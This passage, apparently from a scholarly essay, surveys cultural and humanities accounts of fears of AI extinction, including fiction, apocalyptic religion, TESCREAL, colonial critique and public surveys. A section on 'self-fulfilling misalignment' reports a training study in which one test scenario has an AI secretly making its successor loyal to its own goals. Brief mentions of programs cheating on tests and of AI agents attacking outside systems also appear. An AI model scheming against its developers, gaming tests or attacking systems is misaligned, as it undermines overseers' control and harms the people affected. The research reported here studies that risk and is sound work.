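Falk does not think people should avoid stupid machines. In Laurence Sterne's *Tristram Shandy*, a retired soldier, Uncle Toby, cannot explain a siege to his visitors until he gets a map. The map helps everyone in the room to use their judgement, though it has none itself. Falk used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, similarly. He prompted it with a sentence about a woman walking into a boardroom, and the continuation described her as wearing a school uniform. He thought this taught him something about the society whose texts the model was trained on.

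Some of Falk's essay is now dated. He wrote that nobody knew how to build a system that grasps there is a complex universe beyond its data. Machines that prove theorems and carry out long tasks are hard to call stupid, even if they still misjudge some situations. But the danger in Spenser would remain even if Artegall's assistant were cleverer, because he would have fewer mistakes to correct and would probably stop watching it sooner.

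### Heffernan on fiction taken literally

Heffernan makes a stronger claim than Falk. She argues that the fear of human extinction from AI comes from fiction, not science, and that it arose because mathematicians and engineers read figurative stories literally.

Heffernan's main example is Alan Turing. In 1951 he wrote that at some stage people should expect machines to take control, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". Butler's 1872 novel is a satire whose characters destroy every invention of the past 271 years because they fear that machines will evolve and take over. Butler later wrote in a preface that the argument about evolving machines was an example of "specious misuse of analogy". Heffernan thinks Turing missed the satire. I. J. Good, his wartime colleague at Bletchley Park, added in the 1960s that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. Stanley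 Kubrick then consulted Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky for his film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and HAL, the film's murderous computer, became a standard by which later researchers measured their machines. Heffernan describes this as a circle in which fiction inspires science that inspires fiction.

She borrows a distinction from the critic Frank Kermode, who held that a fiction becomes a myth when people forget it is a fiction. She also argues that people in the AI industry cannot admit how much it harms society and the environment, so they transfer their guilt to an imaginary culprit, the rogue machine.

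The claim about origin is partly right, since Turing and Good named their literary sources themselves. But both also gave reasons. Turing's were that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. *The human era is ending* (Gray, 2023) quotes Good's argument, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and these would leave human intelligence far behind. This argument does not depend on fiction. Journalists were also responding to real machines, though they may have had *R.U.R.* in mind too. According to the Oxford University Press blog (2018), when a pilot model of Turing's ACE computer went on show, the press found it almost as frightening as the atom bomb, and newspapers of the 1940s warned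 that humans might become extinct as "victims of their own brain products".

Even if the idea had come entirely from novels, it could still be true. Leo Szilard, the physicist behind the 1945 petition, read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, a novel with atomic bombs in it, the year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and the real bombs that used such a reaction worked. To find out whether Good was right, a critic has to examine his premises. She might argue, for example, that each improvement in a machine could be harder to find than the last, so progress slows even as the designers get cleverer. That objection would apply equally if Good had never read science fiction.

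The diagnosis has the same limit, because a fear that displaces another may still be justified. There is also little evidence that one fear about AI drives out the others, at least among the public. Clearer Thinking, a group that publishes psychological studies, asked people about 16 concerns about AI and found that those who worried about one tended to worry about the rest. A single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. This does not rule out displacement among executives, or displacement of fear about the climate onto AI, which is the case Heffernan has in mind.

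The origin of a belief matters when someone has no other reason to hold it. Anyone who expects a robot revolt only because he has seen *The Terminator* should become less confident once he notices this. Origins can also explain why people picture a rebellion like the one in *R.U.R.* more readily than a slow decline like the one in Forster. Heffernan believes that the industry has nothing but stories, and that fiction "often stands in place of any proof". Her history of the idea cannot establish this, because it is a claim about evidence. Nor can the part that religious ideas of the end of the world may have played. Butler's preface does not settle the matter either, because an author's statement that he was joking about machines is not evidence of what machines will do. Heffernan also relies on his explanation to fix what *Erewhon* means, although she values fiction because it stays open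 to many readings.

### What the public fears

If such stories had frightened the public, surveys should show some sign of it. Cave and colleagues asked 1,078 people in the UK about the eight hopes and fears. The percentages below for excitement, concern and likelihood count only answers near the ends of a ten-point scale.

| Storyline | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
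|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Dominance | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| Gratification | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Immortality | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |

Nearly a third of respondents thought it likely that computers would become more powerful than people. Gratification was presented as a hope and described as offering a perfect friend who was always there to listen, yet almost three times as many people were concerned about it as excited. The figures for obsolescence are flawed because its description mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs, and so overlapped with alienation.

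The survey cannot show that fiction caused any of this. When 622 respondents described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction, six of whom named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. People do not always know where their fears come from, so these answers prove little either way. Surprisingly, respondents with lower incomes and less education had heard of an uprising less often than the others (39% against 47%), although tabloids often illustrate news about AI with pictures of the Terminator. An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could show some people a film about a robot revolt and others a film about something else, then ask both groups about AI a month later.

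More recent research suggests that people care more about work than about a machine revolt. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. A poll in the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* found that 39% of UK adults saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity. Survey slides that Simperl presented in *More fear than hope* (2026) show that majorities would support slowing AI down to protect jobs. The message test does not measure belief, because someone can believe that AI might kill everybody and still find the idea too remote to act on. But if films have made people fear extinction, that fear has had little effect on what moves them to act.

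Stories may have more influence on the small number of people who design and buy AI. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the anthropologist Beth Singler says that most AI stories are by and for young white men, and that this directly influences researchers. Dihal finds it "slightly terrifying" that a 100-page US Navy report referred to Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics. These fictional laws forbid robots to harm people, and many of Asimov's stories are about how they go wrong. But the reference doesn't show that anyone used the laws to design a weapon, and the influence of stories on research is hard to measure.

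### Stories as training data

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, including novels about rebellious machines, reviews of *The Terminator* and technical papers on how AI might deceive its developers. Some researchers suspect that a model trained on such text will behave like the AI it describes. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, and call a system "misaligned" if it acts against its developers' intentions. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) describe *Alignment Pretraining* as the first controlled study of the idea.

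They trained four language models that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL. The third was trained on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents in which an AI misbehaves, and the fourth on ordinary text plus documents in which an AI behaves well. The added documents made up about 1% of the total. They were written by other language models and ranged from research papers and news reports to science fiction and film plots.

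The team then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one aligned and one misaligned but tempting. In one of them, an AI has to design its successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or secretly loyal to its own. The artificial documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they tested whether a lesson carried over to new cases. The models chose the misaligned answer at these rates:

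| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The results for good examples are much stronger than those for bad ones. A model that picked answers at random would choose the misaligned one half the time, so neither 45% nor 51% suggests a settled tendency to misbehave. The good examples also worked on questions without matching documents, where the bad examples made no difference. Removing discussion of AI helped, but less than adding good examples.

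Before releasing a model, developers train it further on conversations and examples of preferred answers, and Tice and colleagues did the same with all four of theirs. After this training, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had learned from good examples chose misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. However, some of their other models, which were trained on the bad examples only near the end of the first stage, did stay worse afterwards. The timing of the exposure may therefore matter as much as the exposure itself.

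The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and far less capable than the leading systems. The researchers had the resources for only one training run for each kind of text, and they left out several methods that large companies use in later training. Learning from good examples also lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points on average. Most importantly, choosing between two written answers is very different from acting well over hours of work with real tools.

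Literary scholars also cannot conclude from the main results that stories matter more than technical papers, because the added documents mixed fiction with news and research, and the filter removed ordinary discussion of AI as well as villains. The results do count against simply keeping frightening stories away from models. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful act and decides against it, so they contain the danger too. The researchers thank a group called Hyperstition for collecting hundreds of thousands of stories about aligned AI, some of which they used in training.

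The experiment also makes it harder to separate an idea's origin from its truth. Usually a story about a rebellious machine has no effect on whether machines rebel. But if models pick up habits from stories, a fear that began in fiction could become more accurate because people kept writing about it. Heffernan's charge of literal reading would then fit the training process better than it fits Turing, because models are trained on satires and technical forecasts in the same way. So far, there is only weak evidence that stories make models behave harmfully. A developer who removed every novel about robots from the training data would still have to decide what to do about works of history, from which Čapek's Robots say they learned to kill.

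## Cultural critics of the talk of extinction

Heffernan traces the fear of extinction to novels that engineers took literally. Other critics trace it to religion, to business, or to a colonial idea of who counts as human. They are less interested in whether AI could kill everybody than in why people say it could. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates risk, notes that in 2023 the Washington Post quoted some who thought such claims "sound closer to a religion than research".

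### An old pattern in a new vocabulary

The word "apocalypse" originally meant a revelation. In ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as the Book of Revelation, someone learns from a heavenly source that the present world is about to end and that God will replace it with a better one. Scholars use "apocalypticism" for the broader belief that the present world will soon end, often with a transformed world to follow.

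Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, recognised an apocalyptic pattern in popular books by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and other enthusiasts for robots and AI. His *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) gives the pattern four features, quoted in *Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026). Believers divide the world in two, feel alienated in it, expect a radically new world that ends the division, and expect to live there in purified bodies. Kurzweil fits the pattern closely. He sets the mind against a body that falls ill and dies, and expects the conflict to end at the "Singularity", when people merge with software.

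Moravec and Kurzweil looked forward to all this. People who warn that AI will kill everyone expect no new world afterwards, so Geraci's pattern fits the promises better than the warnings. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, combines the promises and warnings into one story with six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue, and a utopia. In the AI version, human bodies are imperfect, and the prophecy is that technology will free people from them. Mass unemployment follows, then a superintelligence that does not share human values. A brilliant researcher finds out how to control it, and an age of abundance begins. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

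The story holds together only because it takes the prophecy and the utopia from optimists and the danger from pessimists. It is also loose enough to fit many real campaigns, such as the eradication of smallpox, which had a diseased world, a call to action, terrible epidemics, a rescue by vaccinators, and finally a world without the disease. Thelot has better evidence in Wikipedia's list of more than 200 predictions of apocalyptic events. Every date on it that has passed is a reason to distrust the next person who names one. But nobody would have survived to list a correct prediction of human extinction, and most of the entries rest on scripture.

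Singler studies what the fear does to the people who feel it. In what she calls an "anthropology of anxiety", she records incidents of fear, describes their forms, and looks for the cultural influences behind them. She also studies hope, because she thinks that people who long for a perfect future are anxious about the present. At a British transhumanist conference of about sixty people, mostly young men, she heard a speaker say that technology could phase out suffering and that his listeners should not just write articles about it. Singler told some members that their search for the ultimate ground of the good sounded rather like talk about God, which they strongly denied.

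She found despair on LessWrong, an online forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded for people who want to reason better. In 2010 a member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it, including the dead, whose minds it could simulate. Yudkowsky banned the topic and said the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. It reminded other members of the God they had heard about in Sunday school. People evidently don't need to believe in God to fear something very like hell, since 84% of those who answered the religion question in the forum's 2016 survey held no religious views.

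Singler explains such fears by adapting the anthropologist Mary Douglas's description of dirt as "matter out of place". Soil is harmless in a flower bed but disgusting on a plate. Singler thinks AI similarly disturbs people as "mind out of place", because they sense a mind where they do not expect one. She is less interested in whether a prophecy comes true than in what it implies about how people ought to live now. Her account is persuasive about the two groups she studied, but Roko's idea plays no part in the usual argument that AI could kill everyone, so someone could find the idea ridiculous and still think the argument is sound.

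Lagerkvist and her co-authors compare the statements of well-known men in AI with those of the prophets of the Hebrew Bible. They liken the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that AI might extinguish "the light of consciousness itself" to the words of Jeremiah, who looked to the heavens and saw that "they had no light". They think that people in a culture shaped by the Bible remember, without noticing, how a prophet sounds, and that anyone who sounds like one gains authority. They do not claim that Harari was thinking of Jeremiah. Biblical prophets also gave people hope, because a god who sent warnings had not abandoned them. Lagerkvist and her co-authors see a similar mixture of warning and hope in Sam Altman, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction and told an audience at Davos in 2024 that his company was nervous too but could manage.

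Some of their evidence is thin. They read Altman's words "we'll see in the coming years" as those of a seer, though they admit the phrase may sound commonplace. When Harari denies that he is a prophet, they reply that Amos denied it too, which leaves Harari no way to reject the label. They also searched for texts that combined AI with doomsday and the end times, so their sample can't show how many people who worry about AI use such language.

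They are more careful in closing, where they list the criteria by which the Hebrew Bible distinguishes true prophets from false ones, including whether their predictions come true, and leave open what these imply for AI. Judging a warning by whether it comes true can mislead, because the warning may look false afterwards if people act on it. Jonah announced that Nineveh would fall in forty days, but the people repented and God spared the city.

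These parallels, like the borrowings from fiction that Heffernan found, cannot show that the warnings are wrong, but they do affect how much weight to give to testimony. If a culture prepares people to expect the end of the world, the number of clever people who feel it is near is weaker evidence than it seems. But the catastrophic-risk argument contains no revelation or chosen people, and Thelot's conclusion about policy would require an objection to one of the argument's steps.

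### Whom the warnings serve

A company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extremely powerful, which may attract investors. It may also prefer a debate about machines that do not exist yet to one about the people its current systems treat unfairly. Lagerkvist and colleagues quote the CNN journalist Catherine Thorbecke, who noticed that executives were warning of extinction while racing to put AI into products that reach billions of people.

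Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's team on AI ethics, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who once supported longtermism, add an ideology to the commercial motive. They call it TESCREAL. The acronym, spelled out on a page of Gebru's research institute, DAIR's *TESCREAL*, combines the names of seven overlapping movements:

- Transhumanism seeks to overcome the limits of human biology through technology.
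- Extropianism was an early form of transhumanism that hoped for endless growth in intelligence and lifespan.
- Singularitarianism expects machine intelligence to take off and change everything, and wants to bring this about safely.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, looks forward to people merging with machines and spreading through space.
- Rationalism, in this sense, is the outlook of the community around LessWrong.
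- Effective altruism uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good.
- Longtermism makes the welfare of people in the far future a leading moral priority.

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the race to build AGI descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by deciding who should have children. Gebru and Torres think that the eugenicists' prejudices about race, class, sex and disability are still widespread in the movement to build AGI. They say this has led to systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" and of benefiting humanity helps the builders avoid accountability.

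Some evidence supports this ancestry. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a leading British eugenicist. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that humanity becomes less intelligent because clever people have fewer children, although he expected genetic engineering to make this irrelevant. The history matters if the same people are to decide which human traits AI should preserve or improve.

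The acronym explains less about the dispute over extinction, because it covers people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky thinks everyone will die if AI development goes ahead. The investor Marc Andreessen says that AI will save the world and that we have a moral obligation to build it. Many effective altruists work mainly on malaria or factory farming. A shared ancestry doesn't explain why one transhumanist wants to stop and another wants to speed up, and the usual argument for catastrophe has no premise about heredity. The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on the ancestry either. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. An engineer can check a program that reads X-rays against later diagnoses, but nobody can list in advance everything an all-purpose system should and should not do.

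In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, discusses similar themes from an arts perspective. He describes a "techno-utopian complex" of transhumanism, longtermism and total utilitarianism (which judges outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare). He thinks it has made existential risk studies attractive to the technology industry, which helps fund them. His best point is that books on AI risk often discuss "alignment", or making AI share human values, as though people agreed on those values. According to Grba, the physicist Max Tegmark mentions the difficulty of teaching even "kindergarten ethics" to a machine but never discusses why human goals conflict. An employer and a trade union may want different things from the same software, and no technical method can settle whose goals the software should serve.

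Grba is less reliable on the argument itself. He complains that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* never explains how a superintelligence would emerge, but its second chapter describes possible paths to one. He also sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose, but the usual argument is that such software would seek power only as a means to its goal. His remarks about the psychological immaturity of computer scientists, even if true, have no bearing on either question.

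One test of whether the warnings serve companies is what the people who give them ask for. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a six-month pause in the training of AI systems. The Center for AI Safety helped to draft a Californian bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests and made large companies legally liable, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount in *AI going rogue?*, a review of academic writing on existential risk. Large companies might welcome some expensive rules because small rivals could not afford them, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed this bill, which the governor vetoed. It is hard to see these proposals, or Geoffrey Hinton's decision to leave Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, as advertisements.

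Companies can also benefit from the charge that fear of AI is religious. In his 2023 essay arguing that AI would save the world, Andreessen dismissed people who fear it as a millenarian cult. He has invested heavily in technology firms, and regulation could cost him money. If self-interest discredits a company's warnings, it should equally discredit an investor's reassurances. Readers would do better to judge both by their arguments than by their stated intentions.

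### Whose world is ending

People who warn about extinction usually speak for humanity as a whole. In *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*, Syed Mustafa Ali (2019) of the Open University argues that the world they fear losing is the world order that Europeans began to build by conquest after Columbus's voyage of 1492. He argues that the West still dominates this order, although most former colonies have been independent for decades.

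Ali uses the term "white crisis" for periods in which people of other races challenge white dominance and many white people feel under threat. One such crisis produced Lothrop Stoddard's *The Rising Tide of Color* (1920), which warned that white supremacy was in danger. Ali cites the geographer Alastair Bonnett's observation that writers in Britain announced the doom of the white race in the same period that they most openly proclaimed its supremacy. He regards the election of Donald Trump in 2016 and Britain's vote to leave the European Union as responses to a new white crisis. He suggests that the fear of AI may be another such response, and that it may work as a strategy for keeping white people in charge, though perhaps only a rhetorical one.

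Ali also traces the fear further back than Geraci does. Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk, divided history into three ages and identified the Muslim ruler Saladin with the Antichrist, the great enemy in Christian accounts of the last days. Columbus held similar beliefs and hoped to free Jerusalem from Muslim rule. For Ali, European expectations of the end of the world have been tied to conquest from the start. He objects that Geraci writes about "our" religious concerns as if everybody shared them. In *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology*, Ali (2024) extends the argument by proposing to study the supposed existential risk through the connections between religion, race and political power.

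Bostrom's definition lends Ali some support. In the century after 1492, war, forced labour and above all disease killed most of the people of the Americas and destroyed whole societies. None of this counts as an existential catastrophe under his definition, because humanity as a whole kept its potential. In his 2002 paper, he described even the worst wars and plagues so far as ripples on the great sea of life. A descendant of the Aztecs could reasonably ask why the destruction of her ancestors' society is placed in a lower category than a future in which humanity never travels in space.

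Ali's main evidence that white anxiety explains the fear of AI is that the two appeared together and that the people involved are mostly white, male and Western. That does not show that one caused the other. AI also improved quickly in those years, which would have alarmed some people whatever was happening in politics. The Chinese scientists Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng, who had no obvious reason to defend Western dominance, signed the 2023 statement. And if everyone died, the people at the bottom of the world order would die too. They have a different grievance, that a few companies, most of them in California, are taking the risk for them without asking. Ali's argument is most useful on this point, because it applies even if the danger is real.

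Posthumanist scholars question the idea of a fixed, separate and superior human being. The best known of them on this subject is the American literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), she describes her horror at a passage in which Moravec imagines a robot surgeon copying a person's mind into a computer. She asks how anyone came to think that a mind could do without its body. Part of her answer is that scientists after the Second World War learned to treat information as the same whatever carries it. She also points to an older idea that a person is an independent will that owns its body as property. In her view, this at best described the small part of humanity with the wealth and leisure to think of themselves that way.

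Much talk of extinction still assumes that humanity has a single will and a potential to fulfil, and that a superintelligence would be pure calculation. Hayles would accept neither description. People think with their hands, their notebooks and one another, and they depend on bacteria to digest food. Donna Haraway argued in her "Cyborg Manifesto" (1985) that the boundaries between people, animals and machines were already breaking down. If she was right, there is no original human nature to defend against machines.

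That conclusion is a weak answer to the fear of death. A woman with a pacemaker and a smartphone may not be purely natural, but she can still be killed and would not want to be. People who warn of extinction also need not believe that human nature is fixed. Bostrom wants people to be free to change theirs. He and Hayles disagree about which changes would be good. Hayles accepts that people will live with intelligent machines, but she wants people to remain bodily, finite and dependent on the rest of the living world, and she rejects the hope of living forever as software. She would therefore regard some of the futures Bostrom hopes for as failures.

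Posthumanism challenges some of the other humanities accounts more seriously. Krook defines autonomy as freedom from external control, and Hayles doubts that anyone has ever had such freedom. The challenge to Anders and Vallor is weaker, because both start from the idea that people have no fixed nature and make themselves with the things around them.

### What a review of 81 papers found

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who study the politics and social effects of technology in Switzerland and Germany, wanted to know what academic authors take for granted when they write about AI escaping human control. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for texts that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue" or "uncontrollable" AI. They kept only English texts that dealt mainly with existential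 risk and AI's part in it.

The search produced 233 results, 159 from Scopus and 74 from Web of Science. After removing 45 duplicates, the team checked the abstracts of the remaining 188 and kept 110. At least two of the three researchers read each of these and filled in a coding sheet, a standard list of questions about how the paper defined AI and linked it to existential risk, how it treated time and probability, and which social and material conditions it discussed. They dropped another 29 papers at this stage, which left 81.

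Bareis and colleagues found that many authors described AI as a competitor of human beings. These authors measured its progress by chess, Go and tests that people also take, and drew conclusions from the results about its general abilities. A considerable proportion also associated loss of control with consciousness, sentience or a sense of self. One wrote that AI would develop motivations once it became aware of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues complain that such authors assume machines will reach these states but do not explain how. The papers also tended to shift from discussing AI to discussing AGI without clearly defining AGI. A few authors thought definitions did not matter much and the discussion should start from what needs protection, such as human rights.

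The reviewers found calculations of time and probability throughout the papers. Several papers cited a survey in which experts gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2061. One author put the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5%, and another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues think that such figures make guesses look objective and turn the people who produce them into experts on the future. They also cite the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who noticed that the "if" easily drops out of speculation about technology. An author begins with what would follow if a machine became superintelligent, and a few pages later discusses what to do about it as though it were going to happen.

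The last and most lopsided finding was that almost none of the 81 papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics. Most presented AI as an independent agent that kept getting more capable. Among the exceptions, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that progress would run into physical and resource limits. Another author compared an AI that nobody controls with an economic system that already manipulates people for profit. Singler, a third exception, treats expectations about AI as changing how people see themselves now.

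Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", a historian's term for problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible developments that politicians should put first. They list questions for readers to ask of any such paper, including whether it treats people and machines as alike, how its authors claim to know the probabilities they give, and whether they or their employers gain from the attention.

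The review establishes that a good deal of academic writing on the subject is careless. It is harder to say how much, because the review reports its findings as "many papers" or "a considerable proportion" without giving numbers. The reviewers also do not say how often people who read the same paper agreed about it. They acknowledge that their databases omit many publications and apparently some points of view. Much technical work on AI safety appears as conference papers, preprints and company reports. This work often addresses a particular fault, such as a program that cheats on its tests, without mentioning existential risk, so a search for that phrase would miss it. The corpus also stops in September 2024, well before the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents attacked outside organisations' systems.

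The finding about consciousness weakens the papers that rely on consciousness, but the usual argument does not rely on it. The finding about missing conditions is more serious, because an author who predicts superintelligence by a certain date has to say where the chips, electricity and money will come from, and who might refuse to supply them. Leaving these out also hides the best opportunities to prevent a disaster, because governments can control chip sales more easily than they can correct a machine's aims.

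The introduction to the review claims that close ties between Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential-risk agenda into the centre of American policy. This is hard to accept, because Andreessen campaigned against that agenda and Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. People who share an interest in superintelligence can disagree about whether to fear it, and critics who miss this may attack potential allies.

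### Whether the warnings distract from present harms

In 2023 an editorial in Nature told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The complaint was already familiar. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, a scholar in the arts and humanities observed that stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to discuss, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. Bareis and colleagues argue more generally that politicians and the public have limited attention, so attention given to one imagined future is taken from something else.

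In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people less concerned about matters such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, drew attention to its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

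People remained aware of AI's present threats even after reading apocalyptic warnings, according to the University of Zurich, where Hoes and Gilardi work. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones. The result is unlikely to reflect sympathy on the researchers' part for people who fear extinction. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post that welcomed the result, complained that Hoes had called such people's concern "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. The Clearer Thinking survey, in which worries about AI tended to go together, also supports the finding.

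The charge that talk of extinction distracts the public from present risks looks wrong, at least in its simple form. Reading a few headlines in a survey is different from hearing about doom every week for years, but no comparable evidence supports the charge. Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The experiments cannot settle what happens in governments, newspapers and foundations, because a survey participant can easily worry about two things at once, whereas a minister has limited time. Individual cases point in both directions. The British government limited its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to the most advanced systems, which excluded much of the software that already decides who gets a job or a benefit. The president of the European Commission had repeated the warning about extinction in a speech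 before the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, yet the act covers recruitment software as well as the most powerful models. For broader evidence, researchers could count parliamentary questions, news stories and research grants on each kind of harm before and after the statement of May 2023.

They would also have to work out what would have happened otherwise. A donor who pays for research on controlling superintelligence might otherwise have given the money to pandemic research, rather than to helping people arrested because of faulty face recognition. Some measures also serve both causes. A law that makes companies test their systems and pay for the damage they do would help people harmed by algorithms today, whatever fear prompted it.

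Campaigners who warn of extinction may waste more of their own side's effort than they divert from others. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages and found that extinction mobilised people least. They conclude that campaigns built around existential risk have not produced lasting public pressure. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between the story and their own lives.

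## Assumptions these accounts share with catastrophic-risk arguments

Cultural critics share many assumptions with people who warn of extinction, though they often treat them as opponents. Bostrom complained in 2009 that recent years had produced only three serious books and one major paper on existential risk. In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees wrote that only a small community of serious thinkers had addressed it. In a Cambridge dissertation in political thought, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, Hecker (2018) replies that Heidegger, Arendt and Anders had already addressed it after the Second World War, describing the change that came when nuclear weapons first gave people the means to destroy themselves. Hecker is pointing out a resemblance rather than an influence, since political theory plays little part in the study of existential risk.

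Risk researchers want to know what to do, whereas the post-war philosophers wanted to understand what had happened to people who now had to ask that question. Hecker thinks that risk research turns the future into a technical problem, in which people can imagine only the futures that possible technologies allow. Heidegger would have called this enframing. Despite these differences, five assumptions recur in both literatures, and each has its critics.

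### Technology escapes its makers

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the boldest version of this claim in a 1954 book translated as *The Technological Society*. He used "technique" to mean any method people adopt because it is the most efficient available, whether for making steel, running an office or winning an election. He thought technique had become autonomous because once people agree to judge methods by efficiency, they no longer really choose between them, since anyone who looked at the same figures would pick the same one.

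In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner tried to explain how people lose control of what they have built. A speech in December 1964 had set him thinking, when a student leader at Berkeley told a crowd to put their bodies on the gears of the machine and make it stop. One reason Winner gave is what he called the technological imperative. The Society Pages gives the example of cars, which are little use without roads, petrol and traffic control. Each of these needs further systems, so a society that chooses cars also commits itself to most of what comes with them. Winner's other main idea was "reverse adaptation", which Mars Hill Audio explains as people adjusting their ends to fit the means they have. For example, a school that buys software for marking multiple-choice tests may start to teach only what such tests can measure. According to The Frailest Thing's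 *Reframing Technocracy*, Winner therefore thought it more important to ask "What governs?" than "Who governs?", because the same requirements may bind whoever holds office.

Bostrom's best-known examples involve a single machine, such as the one that turns the solar system into a calculator, but his 2002 paper also contains an idea much closer to Ellul's. Bostrom wrote that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to prevent people from developing it. He thought people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive, so he advised slowing down dangerous ones and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies.

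Ellul, Winner and Bostrom agree that an inventor's good intentions are not enough to keep technology under human control. Bostrom treats the loss of control as a future danger that better engineering could prevent, but Ellul thought it had already happened, through methods that have no aims, and that a new method for controlling machines would only add to them. Winner's position is between theirs. He admired Ellul's analysis but, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Autonomous Technology*, criticised him for ignoring human agency, since people had let technology get out of control.

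Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, rejects every form of the assumption as technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. The metaphor fits an inventor working alone, but an army has less choice about using a technology once its enemy has adopted it.

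### Competition overrides restraint

Ellul considered a case of this kind in *Propaganda* (1962). A democracy that faces a dictatorship skilled in propaganda must produce its own or risk losing. But citizens who rely on propaganda stop thinking for themselves, so the democracy defends itself by a method that makes its people less fit for democracy. This can happen even if nobody is malicious or mistaken about the danger the dictatorship poses.

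*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, expects something similar in the workplace, where people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems that work alone. If these teams are faster than people working unaided, they could win business even if their output reflects human values less well. More and more of the important work would then drift away from what people care about. For example, a newspaper editor who insisted on checking every story herself might lose her job before her readers noticed that she was right to check.

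The two literatures agree more closely on the role of competition than on anything else. Jedlička, again the main dissenter, argues that people who feel threatened organise, and that their resistance can slow or reverse a trend. The history of gene editing offers some support. A clinic that sold gene-edited babies would find customers, yet many countries forbid the practice, and in 2019 a Chinese court jailed He Jiankui, the scientist who first tried it. Such a ban is easier to keep when rivals gain little by breaking it quickly. Competition is therefore better understood as a pressure that varies from case to case and is strongest when an advantage comes fast and nobody can check what the others are doing.

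### Survival is not all that matters

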